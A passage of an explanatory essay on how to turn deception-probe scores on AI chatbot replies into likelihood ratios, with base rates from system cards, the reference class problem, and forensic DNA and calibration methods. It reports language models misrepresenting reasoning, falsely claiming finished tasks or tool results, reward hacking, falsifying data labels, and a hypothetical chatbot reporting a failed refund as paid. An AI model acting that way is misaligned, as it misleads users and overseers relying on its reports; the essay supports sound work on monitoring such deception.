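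OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A monitor read the models' chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from the reasoning version of GPT-5.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives deception rates of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. Chain-of-thought monitors again judged the traffic, which came from trials before GPT-5.2's release. They counted invented facts and false claims about tools, but also reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and answers more confident than the model's reasoning, though an overconfident answer isn't necessarily a lie.

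*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports each category separately. They used GPT-5 to grade replies from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with GPT-5.2. The grader could read the reasoning behind each reply. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies.

| What the model did | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
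|---|---|---|
| Presented information as true though its reasoning indicated otherwise | 268 | 322 |
| Claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when it had not | 256 | 259 |
| Presented uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |
| Misstated what a tool returned, or invented a result | 65 | 207 |
| Used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11 | 35 |
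| Claimed first-hand experience of the physical world | 49 | 35 |
| Claimed to be working in the background | 16 | 8 |

The behavior in the top row is the closest to lying, and it occurs in about one in 310 replies from GPT-5.4. If the refund chatbot received a "refund failed" message and reported success, its reply would count as a false claim about tools. Such claims occur in about one in 480 replies from GPT-5.4 and one in 1,500 from GPT-5.2.

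If no reply falls into two categories, the rows add up to 1.1% for GPT-5.4 and 0.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's earlier figure for GPT-5.2 was 1.6%, so using different categories and a different sample of traffic changed the same model's rate by a factor of almost two.

Williams and colleagues also excluded traffic from businesses that use the models through OpenAI's API, which is how a shop would usually run a chatbot, so their data doesn't cover cases like the refund reply. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. A reply may contain a dozen statements, so the rate per statement is probably lower.

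The graders make mistakes too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the grader for invented facts has relatively low precision, so a relatively large share of its flags are wrong. Graders also depend on the model's reasoning to show what it is doing, and OpenAI reports that reading this from the reasoning became substantially harder with GPT-6 Astra. A lower measured rate in a newer model could therefore mean that the model deceives less or that its deception is harder to detect.

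OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged 13.62% of them for minor misbehaviour and 0.063% for serious misbehaviour. The minor cases include exaggerated claims of success, but OpenAI also counts unauthorised actions such as searching for passwords, so neither figure is a rate of lying.

An investigator without access to suitable logs could use another method from Williams and colleagues. They took WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older chatbots, had newer models rewrite the last reply, and graded the results. Base rates estimated this way were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they started from recent private conversations. If the true base rate is 0.2%, an error of up to a factor of 2.4 in either direction would put the probability of a lie after a flag between 6% and 26%,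 using the running example's likelihood ratio of 73.2.

### Tests that provoke deception

Tests designed to elicit deception produce far higher rates. OpenAI asked its models questions about images it had removed, with strict instructions on the format of the answer. GPT-5.2 answered deceptively 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. Between the same two models, the rate in ordinary traffic fell by almost four-fifths, so the test did not predict even the direction of that change.

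*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) gives seven models software tasks and has another model judge the responses. The overall deception rate was 49.88% when the engineering requirements conflicted and 64.29% when the user was openly trying to deceive someone. GPT-5.5's rates were 2.50% and 44.17%. A model that helps a user deceive a third party may not have lied to the user.

A scenario can lead a model to deceive without instructing it to. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) tested models in conversations about housing, charity and bargaining. Deception was most frequent in the charity conversations, where a model can gain by persuading, and least frequent in the bargaining task, which most models did badly.

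The tester decides how many scenarios contain a reason to deceive, and that choice largely determines the measured rate of deception. Such rates can be used to compare models under pressure, but they cannot serve as base rates for ordinary use.

### One statement, several base rates

Even with a perfect count of the chatbot's lies, the investigator would have to choose which group of statements to take the base rate from, because the refund reply belongs to many groups, each with its own base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The counts below are invented to show how much the choice can matter, and the last column assumes that the likelihood ratio of 73.2 holds in every group.

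| Group | Replies | Lies | Base rate | Probability of a lie after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| Replies about refunds | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| Replies after a "refund failed" message | 100 | 20 | 20% | 95% |
| Replies after that message saying the money had gone out | 25 | 20 | 80% | 99.7% |

The narrowest group resembles the case most closely but has the least data. With 20 lies among 25 replies, the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 93%. The five honest replies are all mistakes, which the probe may flag more often than other honest statements. Narrowing the group can therefore change both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio.

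An investigator who sets the prior at 20% because of the "refund failed" message has already counted that message, and cannot cite it again as a separate reason to think the chatbot lied.

The base rate of lying also depends on the model's instructions. If a shop told its chatbot to discourage refund claims, the relevant rate is how often it lies under that instruction. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and OpenAI reports that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When a few sentences in the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs.

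### Estimating the base rate from flags

A shop could try to estimate its chatbot's base rate from the probe's own flags. Some flags come from lies and the rest from honest statements:

flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives a formula that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

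base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If the probe in the running example flags 1.07% of all statements, the estimate is 0.07% divided by 72.2%, or about 0.1%.

A small error in the false positive rate changes this estimate a lot, because almost all the flags are false. If the rate is really 0.9%, the same flags imply a base rate of 0.24%. If it is 1.1%, the formula gives a negative number, and the best estimate is that the chatbot never lies. An error in the sensitivity matters less. If the probe catches only half as many lies as the shop thinks, the estimate doubles to 0.2%.

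Large samples don't remove the problem. Suppose the shop measures the flag rate on 100,000 statements and the false positive rate on 100,000 others known to be honest. Sampling error alone still leaves a 95% range for the lying rate from zero to about 0.22%. The formula is useless if the shop set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the chatbot's ordinary traffic, because the flag rate will then be 1% no matter how often the chatbot lies.

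Checking the flagged replies against independent records works better because it does not require the false positive rate. If 73 of 1,072 flagged replies turn out to be lies, dividing 73 by the sensitivity of 73.2% gives an estimate of about 100 lies in total. The shop still has to establish what the model believed in each case.

OpenAI's 2.1% for GPT-5 is also a flag rate. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations and that 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% depends on how common deception was in that dataset. If 5% of the conversations were deceptive, the monitor's false positive rate was about 1%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula puts the true rate in ordinary use at 1.3%. If 10% were deceptive, the false positive rate was about 2.2%, which is higher than the 2.1% flag rate, so the estimate falls below zero. The honest conversations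 in the dataset were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, in which case the error rates measured there do not apply to ordinary traffic.

### Complaints, scans and DNA databases

The prior odds also depend on how the statement was found. If a customer complains and the payment record shows that no refund went out, the investigator knows that the reply was false, so the prior is the share of such false replies that are lies. If the shop found the reply only by scanning all its traffic, the prior is the base rate of lies in that traffic.

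A case that starts with a scan can reach the same odds as one that starts with a complaint. Once the investigator finds the payment record, it raises the odds by the same factor either way, because the order in which evidence arrives doesn't change how strongly it supports the conclusion. But a complaint usually comes with some evidence, while a flag from a scan comes with only the probe's score.

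Methods other than probes can also supply independent evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from how users respond. In a case from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, though it knew it had not. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script had simply been given the expected answer. An investigator could confirm that by reading the script, without using a probe.

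Forensic statisticians have argued about a similar question since police began searching DNA databases instead of testing only people they already suspected. Suppose any of a million people could have left a sample at a crime scene, and 10,000 of them are in the database. Someone who didn't leave the sample has a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, and the search finds one match.

Anders Stockmarr argued in 1999 that the size of the database weakens the evidence, and that the likelihood ratio should be 1 / (10,000 × 0.000001), or 100. David Balding and Peter Donnelly had argued in 1996 that the ratio stays at about a million. They thought the search slightly strengthens the case, because it rules out the other 9,999 people in the database.

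Philip Dawid pointed out in 2001 that the two likelihood ratios compare different pairs of competing propositions. Each pair has its own prior odds, and multiplying each ratio by its prior odds gives the same posterior odds.

| Propositions | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching person left the sample, or someone else did | 1 to 999,999 | about 1,010,000 | 1.01 to 1 |
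| Someone in the database left the sample, or someone outside it did | 1 to 99 | 100 | 1.01 to 1 |

Either way, the match leaves the person about as likely to be the source as not. If a witness had already identified the same person, making the prior odds 1 to 10, the match would raise them to about 100,000 to 1. The database case is weak because there is no other evidence, and a reader can't tell this from a report that gives only the likelihood ratio of a million.

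The lesson about prior odds applies to probes, but Balding and Donnelly's point about exclusions doesn't. A DNA sample from one person has only one source, so ruling out other people makes the person who matches more likely to be that source. A chatbot can tell any number of lies, so if a probe doesn't flag the chatbot's replies about parcel sizes, that doesn't make its reply about the refund more likely to be a lie.

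False matches are also much more common in a probe scan. The database search above would produce 0.01 false matches on average, while a probe with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 among 100,000 honest replies. Pollanen argues that this difference explains the DNA dispute, because enlarging the database barely weakens the evidence from a hit when chance matches are very rare, but common chance matches outnumber the real ones.

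An auditor faces Stockmarr's choice of propositions too, and can claim either that a particular reply is a lie or that a batch of 300 replies contains at least one. The probe will flag at least one reply in 95% of such batches if every reply is honest, and in 98.7% if exactly one is a lie, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.04. The ratio of 73.2 applies to a reply chosen before anyone saw the scores, and the auditor cannot use it to support the claim about the batch.

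### Who sets the prior odds

One view is that in court, only the judge or jury should choose the prior. They hear all the evidence, whereas a probe expert knows about activations and error rates but has no special insight into whether the customer is credible or the shop had a reason to stall. An expert who builds the "refund failed" message into the prior may also lead the judge to count it twice.

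Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley proposed a compromise in 1970. The expert would show jurors how the evidence changes a range of prior probabilities, and each juror would find the prior closest to their own view. Laurence Tribe objected in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that asking jurors to put a number on guilt before they have heard all the evidence conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Tribe also feared that precise numbers would lead jurors to neglect evidence that nobody can quantify.

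The main argument for giving results across a range of priors is that people do the calculation badly on their own, as Thompson and Schumann's experiment with a murder case showed. A range also shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior, which a single figure hides. In *Plemel v. Walter* (1987), a paternity case, the Oregon Supreme Court held that an expert who calculates the probability of paternity must use more than one assumption about the strength of the other evidence. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) make a similar proposal for fraud detection in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, that developers state the base rate behind any claim about how many alerts are correct.

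A range of priors can still mislead if its rows are badly chosen. A range that starts at 10% would suit a reply that a customer disputed with good evidence, but it would make a flag from a scan look more reliable than it is. The expert can let the reader choose a row and still explain where each one comes from, as in this table for the refund reply. The last two columns use the false positive rates that 59 and 299 clean test replies would support.

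| Prior probability of a lie | Where it comes from | After a flag, false positive rate 5% | After a flag, false positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | GPT-5.4's false claims about tools, in ordinary ChatGPT use | 3% | 13% |
| 1.6% | GPT-5.2's overall deception rate, in trial traffic | 19% | 54% |
| 20% | Investigator's judgement, given the "refund failed" message | 79% | 95% |
| 50% | Even odds, with no evidence behind them | 94% | 99% |

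In a company's internal inquiry, the same person may run the probe and decide whether the chatbot lied. That person should write down a prior and the reasons for it before looking at the score. If the probe's flag started the inquiry, it is too late to do that, so the prior should start from the base rate of lying in the scanned traffic and rise only with evidence that does not come from the probe.

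## Turning a probe score into a likelihood ratio

The running example's likelihood ratio of 73.2 compares how often the probe flags lies with how often it flags honest statements in general, nearly all of which are true. The payment record confirms that the refund reply was false, and the shop says the chatbot made a mistake. To weigh the flag, the investigator therefore has to compare how often the probe flags lies with how often it flags honest mistakes.

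### Lying compared with what?

The two accounts that a likelihood ratio compares are called propositions. One is that the chatbot lied. The other could be any of these:

- The chatbot made an honest error, such as misreading the payment record.
- It had no settled belief about the refund and guessed.
- It was playing a role, and its reply was a line of fiction.
- Its reply was honest, but on a topic that resembles deception to the probe.

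Guessing is hard to distinguish from lying even without a probe. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) asks models a complex question and a simpler related one, and treats a wrong answer to the first as deceptive if the model's answer to the second contradicts it. The paper acknowledges that a model that can't solve the complex question and answers at random would produce the same pattern.

There is more direct evidence that role-play and similar material set off probes. *Position* (2026) ran deception probes on text that looks deceptive but isn't: sarcasm, games in which the user asks for only wrong answers, role-played characters such as a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that the model was only reciting or translating. The probes often had high false positive rates. The topic of a text may also affect probe scores, which could explain the raised scores that Hollinsworth and colleagues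 found for the Bird Labs model's denials to free users.

Each alternative therefore needs its own false positive rate. The table below keeps the sensitivity at 73.2% and uses hypothetical false positive rates, except for the 1% from the running example. The last column assumes that a lie is 20% likely before the flag and that the stated alternative is the only other possibility.

| Alternative to a lie | Share flagged | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lie after a flag |
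|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | 1% | 73.2 | 95% |
| Honest error | 5% | 14.6 | 79% |
| Role-play | 20% | 3.7 | 48% |

The second row is the right one for the refund reply, because nobody claims the shop's chatbot told the truth. Using the first row would compare it with a chatbot that did.

Learning that the reply was false lowers the ratio from 73 to 15 but strengthens the case against the chatbot, because the prior odds rise by more than the ratio falls. Suppose that 100,000 replies contain 100 lies, 400 honest errors and 99,500 true statements, and that all the lies are false. The probe flags 73 lies, 20 errors and 995 true statements, so a flagged reply has a 7% chance of being a lie. If the investigator then finds that the reply was false, the 995 true statements drop out, leaving 73 lies among 93 flagged replies, or 79%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from prior odds of 100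 to 400 and a ratio of 14.6. Combining those prior odds with the ratio of 73.2 would give 95%, which is wrong because it uses the payment record to set the prior odds but ignores it when choosing the false positive rate.

Few researchers have measured how often probes flag honest errors. According to *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), most earlier work conflates deliberate deception with hallucination, in which a model produces false information without meaning to.

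### Mixed alternatives

Often nobody can say which innocent explanation is the right one. The chatbot may have misread the record, or its instructions may have cast it as a cheerful assistant who always has good news. The false positive rate is then a weighted average:

P(flag | no lie) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ...

Here f₁, f₂, … are the false positive rates for the separate explanations, and w₁, w₂, … are the probabilities of those explanations if the chatbot did not lie. The weights w₁, w₂, … must add up to 1 and be set without using the probe's reading.

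If honest error is 80% likely and role-play 20% likely, the false positive rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%, and the likelihood ratio is 73.2 / 8, or 9.2. The false positive rates have to be averaged before dividing, because averaging the two likelihood ratios with the same weights would give 12.4, which overstates the evidence.

The ratio depends heavily on the weight given to role-play, the less likely explanation, because the probe flags role-play so often. With no chance of role-play the ratio is 14.6, and with an even chance it is 5.9. When an investigator has little basis for choosing the weights, it makes sense to try several. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) did something similar with a forensic test that identifies body fluids. Nobody knew how often each fluid would be present in ordinary samples, so the researchers trained one version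 of the system on data in which a particular fluid was present half the time and another on data in which it was present 90% of the time, then compared the resulting ratios.

Trying several values doesn't help if the plausible range is too wide. Cuellar, for example, relied on a guess to get the ratio of 101 for the zipper pull tab, and cites other forensic researchers' warning that an examiner who can't assess the relevant probabilities doesn't know enough to evaluate the evidence. A probe expert who has no idea whether the chatbot was playing a role could reasonably give a separate ratio for each alternative and leave the weights to whoever decides the case.

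A flag also changes how likely the explanations other than lying are relative to each other. Suppose the probabilities are 20% for a lie, 64% for an honest error and 16% for role-play before a flag, and 70%, 15% and 15% after it. Role-play was a quarter as likely as honest error and is now equally likely, so an investigator who still doubts that the chatbot lied should next read its instructions to check for role-play.

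### The flag and the score behind it

A reply that barely crossed the threshold and one far above it both count as flags, though the second is much stronger evidence.

The earlier model of two bell curves of equal width, also called normal curves, shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose the scores of honest statements have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of lies have a mean of 3. (These are scores before the probe squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, which doesn't change their order.) The likelihood ratio for a particular score, x, is the height of the lie curve at x divided by the height of the honest curve:

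likelihood ratio = e^(−(x − 3)² / 2) / e^(−x² / 2) = e^(3x − 4.5)

A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest statements and 75% of lies, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 75, close to the 73.2 in the running example. The table compares this ratio with the ratios for particular scores.

| Reading | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lie if the prior was 1 in 1,000 | Probability of a lie if the prior was 20% |
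|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 2 (not flagged) | 4.5 | 0.4% | 53% |
| Score just over 2.33 | 12 | 1.2% | 75% |
| Flag, with no score given | 75 | 7% | 95% |
| Score of 3 | 90 | 8% | 96% |
| Score of 4 | 1,800 | 64% | 99.8% |

A likelihood ratio of 75 is correct if we know only that the probe flagged the reply. If we also know that the score was barely over the threshold, we should use 12, because 75 would overstate the evidence sixfold.

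A report that gives every flag the same likelihood ratio of 75 will usually overstate the evidence against a chatbot whose flagged statement was honest. In the model, a score has to reach 2.94 before its own ratio is that high. About 83% of falsely flagged honest statements score below 2.94, compared with 30% of flagged lies.

Forensic experts have often stated only that two samples match or don't, just as a probe's flag reports only whether a score passed a threshold. Ypma (2024), in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, considers how error rates from large performance studies bear on the strength of such statements. A probe's error rates can likewise turn a flag into a likelihood ratio, but the score is worth keeping because it contains more information than the flag. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios*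 (2024) shows that extra information cannot, on average, make an optimal decision worse. This assumes that the likelihood ratios are correct, and they are hard to estimate for extreme scores.

The likelihood ratio of 1,800 for a score of 4 depends on the far tail of the honest curve, since only about three honest statements in 100,000 score above 4. A test with 1,000 honest statements would probably include none of them, so a ratio of 1,800 calculated from that test would assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data.

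A few unusual statements could make that assumption badly wrong. If one honest statement in 1,000 is role-play that scores just like a lie, the ratio at a score of 4 falls from 1,800 to about 640. If one in 100 is, it falls to 95. The flag's ratio changes much less, falling only from 75 to 70 when one honest statement in 1,000 is role-play of this kind. A tester could easily miss the problem, because a sample of 1,000 honest statements would contain about one such statement, and it might not score as high as 4.

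### Converting scores into ratios

The curves for real scores are unknown, so the investigator has to estimate the conversion from known lies and known honest statements. Forensic scientists have the same task when software scores how similar two voices or two fragments of glass are. Once they convert such a score, the score becomes the evidence, as Vergeer (2026) puts it in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*. The ratio then ignores anything else the original measurements could have revealed. A ratio from a probe score likewise ignores whatever else the activations contain.

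Converting a score takes a much simpler model than producing one. Morrison and Poh (2018), in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, describe a typical voice comparison model with 85,988 values to estimate, usually from too little data for its output to be taken at face value. A probe with several thousand weights has the same problem. The second model, which converts the scores, may need only two values. Morrison and Poh insist that its data be separate from the data for the first model and reflect the conditions of the case. In the refund example, that means using replies that were not used to train the probe and did not come from trivia questions.

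**Density estimation** is the most direct method. It fits one smooth curve to the scores of the known lies and another to those of the known honest statements, then divides the height of the first by the height of the second at a given score. It doesn't assume a particular shape for the curves, but the analyst has to choose how much to smooth them. With too little smoothing, a slight change in score changes the ratio a lot, and with too much, all the ratios move towards 1. The ratio can also fall as the score rises. In a simulation in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2016), the ratio dropped sharply near the highest score in the training data, where there were almost no data.

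**Logistic regression** assumes that the logarithm of the ratio rises in a straight line with the score:

ln(likelihood ratio) = a + b × score

In the model with two normal curves, a is −4.5 and b is 3. The method can't produce a ratio that falls as the score rises, provided b is positive, and it needs less data than density estimation. However, logistic regression normally produces the probability of a lie for a statement from its training data, so the investigator has to remove the odds of lying in that data:

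likelihood ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [number of lies / number of honest statements]

Suppose the training data contained 500 lies and 5,000 honest statements, and the probe's output for the refund reply is 0.9. Dividing the output odds of 9 to 1 by the training odds of 1 to 10 gives a likelihood ratio of 90. If the training data had contained equal numbers of lies and honest statements, the same output would give a ratio of 9. Weighting the training data so that each class counts equally has the same effect as dividing by the training odds, so doing both would correct for the imbalance twice.

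The straight line is exactly right if the two groups of scores form normal curves of equal width. Logistic regression still works fairly well when they don't, though in Morrison's simulation its ratios were on average closer to 1 than they should have been. It can fail if every lie in the training data scores higher than every honest statement. The best-fitting line is then infinitely steep, so a slight increase in score could change a reply's rating from almost certainly honest to almost certainly a lie. This can happen with a probe that looks perfect on a small test. The usual remedy is to add a few artificial data points of each kind, which keeps the slope finite.

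**Isotonic regression**, also called the pool-adjacent-violators method, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower likelihood ratio. It sorts the statements by score and marks each lie 1 and each honest statement 0. Wherever a number is followed by a lower one, it averages the numbers involved, repeating until the sequence never falls. Morrison gives the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, which becomes 0, 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1, 1. The 0.67 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1. The sequence has four lies and three honest statements, so dividing by the training odds of 4 to 3 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

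In the same example, the method gives the two top scores a ratio of infinity, although the only evidence is that two lies happened to outscore three honest statements. The ratio also rises in steps, so many different scores share one ratio and a tiny increase in score can move a reply to a much higher one.

Morrison tested these methods on simulated measurements with known true ratios. The table gives the median error over 100 samples, first on a base-10 logarithmic scale and then as the corresponding factor.

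| Conversion method | Error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.072 | 1.2 |
| Density estimation | 0.088 | 1.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.124 | 1.3 |
| Two normal curves of equal width | 0.281 | 1.9 |
| Two normal curves of different widths | 0.552 | 3.6 |

The two normal curves did badly because the real scores were far from normal. Giving the curves different widths made the results worse, because the ratio started to fall above a certain score.

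The ranking of the first three is a weak guide for probes. The simulated population implies that all the true ratios in the test were between about 0.3 and 4, so the test gives little evidence of how the methods handle a ratio of 100. Each method was also trained on 3,000 scores of one kind and 148,500 of the other. Morrison cites a study by Ali in which logistic regression was the most accurate method with only 20 scores of the rarer kind, which is closer to having a handful of confirmed lies. Despite the result in the table, Morrison warns against relying on isotonic regression because it can follow the training data too closely.

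Morrison (2024), in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, proposes stretching and compressing the scores until they match two normal curves of equal width. On simulated and real forensic data, this method produced better-calibrated likelihood ratios than logistic regression.

All of these methods except density estimation and the curves of different widths force the ratio to rise with the score. That is reasonable when comparing voices, but it could be wrong for a probe. If fiction scores higher than lying, the highest scores are weaker evidence of a lie than slightly lower ones, and a method that forces the ratio to rise will hide this. Plotting the scores of honest errors, role-play and lies separately before choosing a method would reveal the problem.

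### Measuring the quality of the ratios

A system that reports likelihood ratios is well calibrated if those ratios match the actual ones. For example, readings with a reported ratio of 100 should be 100 times as common among lies as among honest statements. AUROC can't test this, because it would stay the same if every reported ratio were multiplied by 20.

The usual measure in forensic science is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or **Cllr**. Applied to a probe, the formula is:

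Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over lies + average of log₂(1 + LR) over honest statements]

LR is the likelihood ratio the system reported for each statement. A lie with a ratio of 100 adds only 0.01 to the first average, because the ratio correctly favors deception. An honest statement with a ratio of 100 adds 6.7 to the second, while one with a ratio of 2 adds 1.6. The measure penalizes confident mistakes much more than less confident ones.

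A perfect system has a Cllr of 0. One that always reports a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) points out that a system with a Cllr above 1 is worse than an uninformative one, so an investigator would do better to ignore its ratios. Even a probe with a high AUROC can have a Cllr above 1 if its ratios are far too extreme.

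For the two normal curves three standard deviations apart, Morrison gives a Cllr of 0.24 (lower is better). If the investigator uses only whether the probe flagged each statement, with the threshold at a 1% false positive rate, the Cllr is 0.49. Discarding the scores therefore roughly doubles the Cllr, even though the likelihood ratios for flagged and unflagged statements are both correct.

Now suppose that the refund replies raise every score by one standard deviation and the investigator keeps the old conversion. Every reported ratio is then about 20 times too high, and the Cllr rises from 0.24 to 0.57. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) explains how to separate the error due to imperfect discrimination from the error due to poor calibration. The tester recalibrates the ratios on the test data, using isotonic regression,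 and calculates the Cllr again. The new value, here about 0.24, is the error due to imperfect discrimination, and the difference of 0.33 is due to poor calibration. The probe can still tell lies from honest statements as well as before, but the conversion needs replacing.

Poor calibration can account for most of the error in a likelihood-ratio system. Vergeer describes a system for comparing glass fragments that modelled all the chemical measurements at once. Its Cllr was 0.15, and poor calibration accounted for 70% of that. On similar glass, a system that calibrated its output afterwards had a Cllr of 0.021.

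Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a good Cllr. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated or partly automated likelihood ratio systems and found that 80 reported Cllr. Values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison. The studies used different data, so these differences may reflect how hard the test was as much as how good the system was. Van Lierop and colleagues recommend using shared public datasets.

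The measure also has two limits that matter for accusations of lying. It treats misleading evidence against an honest chatbot as no worse than misleading evidence in favour of a lying one. It also corresponds to even prior odds, as *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) explains, but an auditor scanning ordinary replies starts with odds of perhaps 1 to 999. Van Lierop and colleagues mention an extension, the empirical cross-entropy plot, that covers other prior odds.

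Like a false positive rate, a Cllr may not hold for new kinds of case. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) therefore advises calculating it on data as close as possible to the conditions of the case.

### Limits on extreme ratios

Very high ratios depend on the parts of the curves with the least data, so some forensic scientists cap them. A common method sets **empirical lower and upper bounds**. Within these bounds, the system would still improve decisions even if the test had produced one more seriously misleading ratio. If a calculated ratio falls outside them, the system reports the nearest bound instead.

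Morrison and Poh give the formula. For ratios above 1, the upper bound is the highest ratio t in the test data for which

(M + 1) / (L + 1) + t × (F + 1) / (H + 1) < 1

L is the number of lies in the test, and M is how many of them have a ratio of t or less. H is the number of honest statements, and F is how many of them have a ratio above t. The added 1s are the imagined extra mistakes. The bound therefore can never exceed H + 1, however well the probe seems to work.

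In the model with two normal curves, a test on 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest statements would usually give an upper bound on the likelihood ratio of between 200 and 350. For a score of 4, the investigator would report that bound instead of the model's 1,800. With 100,000 honest statements, the bound would be high enough for the investigator to report 1,800.

The bound guards against extrapolation, but the true ratio may still be lower. If a probe catches 73.2% of lies and flags none of 299 honest replies, the formula allows a ratio of up to about 220 for a flag. The 95% upper limit on the false positive rate from those replies is 1%, which supports a ratio of only 73. An investigator who wants to be confident of not overstating the evidence should use the lower figure.

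Morrison and Poh compared the bounds with methods that pull every ratio towards 1 when data are scarce. They generated 1,000 samples, each with ten scores of each kind, and found the bounds the most cautious method, perhaps too cautious. They also disliked that a score far beyond the bound gets the same ratio as one that only just reaches it. One alternative is logistic regression with enough artificial data points to flatten the line, but someone has to decide how many points to add, and Morrison and Poh admit that their choice was arbitrary.

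Investigators can use existing software for these calculations. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's `lir.algorithms.bayeserror` module applies the bounds to the output of any likelihood ratio system, and *From data to a validated score-based LR system* (Leegwater, Vergeer and colleagues, 2024) explains the whole process using open-source software. *A guideline for the validation of likelihood ratio methods* (2017) proposes a protocol for testing such a system and gives an example of a validation report. All three come from work on physical and biometric traces, where examiners usually know for certain which samples share a source, but researchers who study lying in AI models seldom have such reliable labels.

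### When the probe does not flag a statement

In the running example, an unflagged statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.27. If the shop ran the probe on the refund reply and got no flag, the result would only divide the odds of a lie by 3.7, so the shop would be wrong to present it as proof that the chatbot was honest.

When a statement is unflagged, changing the alternative has little effect on the likelihood ratio. With the hypothetical rates above, the ratio is 0.27 against a true statement, 0.28 against an honest error and 0.34 against role-play. These values are close because most honest statements of every kind go unflagged, which keeps the denominator between 80% and 99%. The numerator, the share of lies that the probe misses, matters much more. To divide the odds of a lie by 100, a probe would have to catch at least 99% of lies.

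For some lies, the absence of a flag is almost no evidence of honesty. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the self-promoting model, their probe missed 82.8% of the lies at a false positive rate of 2%. The likelihood ratio for an unflagged denial from that model is 82.8% / 98%, or 0.84, which would lower a 50% probability of a lie only to 46%.

A score can be evidence of a lie even if the probe doesn't flag it. In the model with two normal curves, a lie is more likely than an honest statement to get any given score above 1.5, but the probe flags nothing below 2.33. Almost three-quarters of the lies it misses score between those values. If the refund reply scored 2, the shop could truthfully report that the probe didn't flag it, although a lie is 4.5 times as likely as an honest statement to get that score.

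### Combining evidence

You can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence if they are independent both among lies and among the honest alternatives. Within each group, knowing one piece must not help predict the other. Evidence from different tools or different people isn't necessarily independent in this way.

Cuellar recounts how an expert witness, Roy Meadow, wrongly assumed independence in the murder trial of Sally Clark, a British mother who had lost two babies in similar circumstances. Meadow put the chance of a sudden unexplained infant death at about 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring treats the deaths as unrelated, but two children in one family share genes and a home. If, for illustration, a family that had already had one such death had a 1 in 100 chance of a second, the chance of two would be 1 in 850,000.

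Two probes that read the same activations have a similar problem. The correct ratio for two flags is

ratio for the first flag × [P(second flag | first flag, lie) / P(second flag | first flag, honest)]

Suppose two probes each have a likelihood ratio of 73.2 on their own. Of the statements the first probe flags, the second also flags 90% of the lies and half of the honest statements. The second flag then multiplies the ratio by only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, for a total of 132, compared with about 5,360 if the flags were independent. If the two probes always agree, the total stays at 73.2.

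When the alternative to lying is a mixture of categories, two probes' flags are dependent even if the probes make independent mistakes within each category. Take the earlier mixture of 80% honest error and 20% role-play. Both probes flag 0.25% of honest errors and 4% of role-play, a weighted average of 1%, and both flag 53.6% of lies, so two flags have a likelihood ratio of 54. Squaring the ratio for one flag, 9.2, would give 84. That is too high because the first flag has already made role-play a more likely explanation, and a second flag is less surprising if the chatbot was playing a role.

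Logistic regression can take account of dependence by learning a weight for each probe from statements that both have scored:

ln(likelihood ratio) = a + b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂

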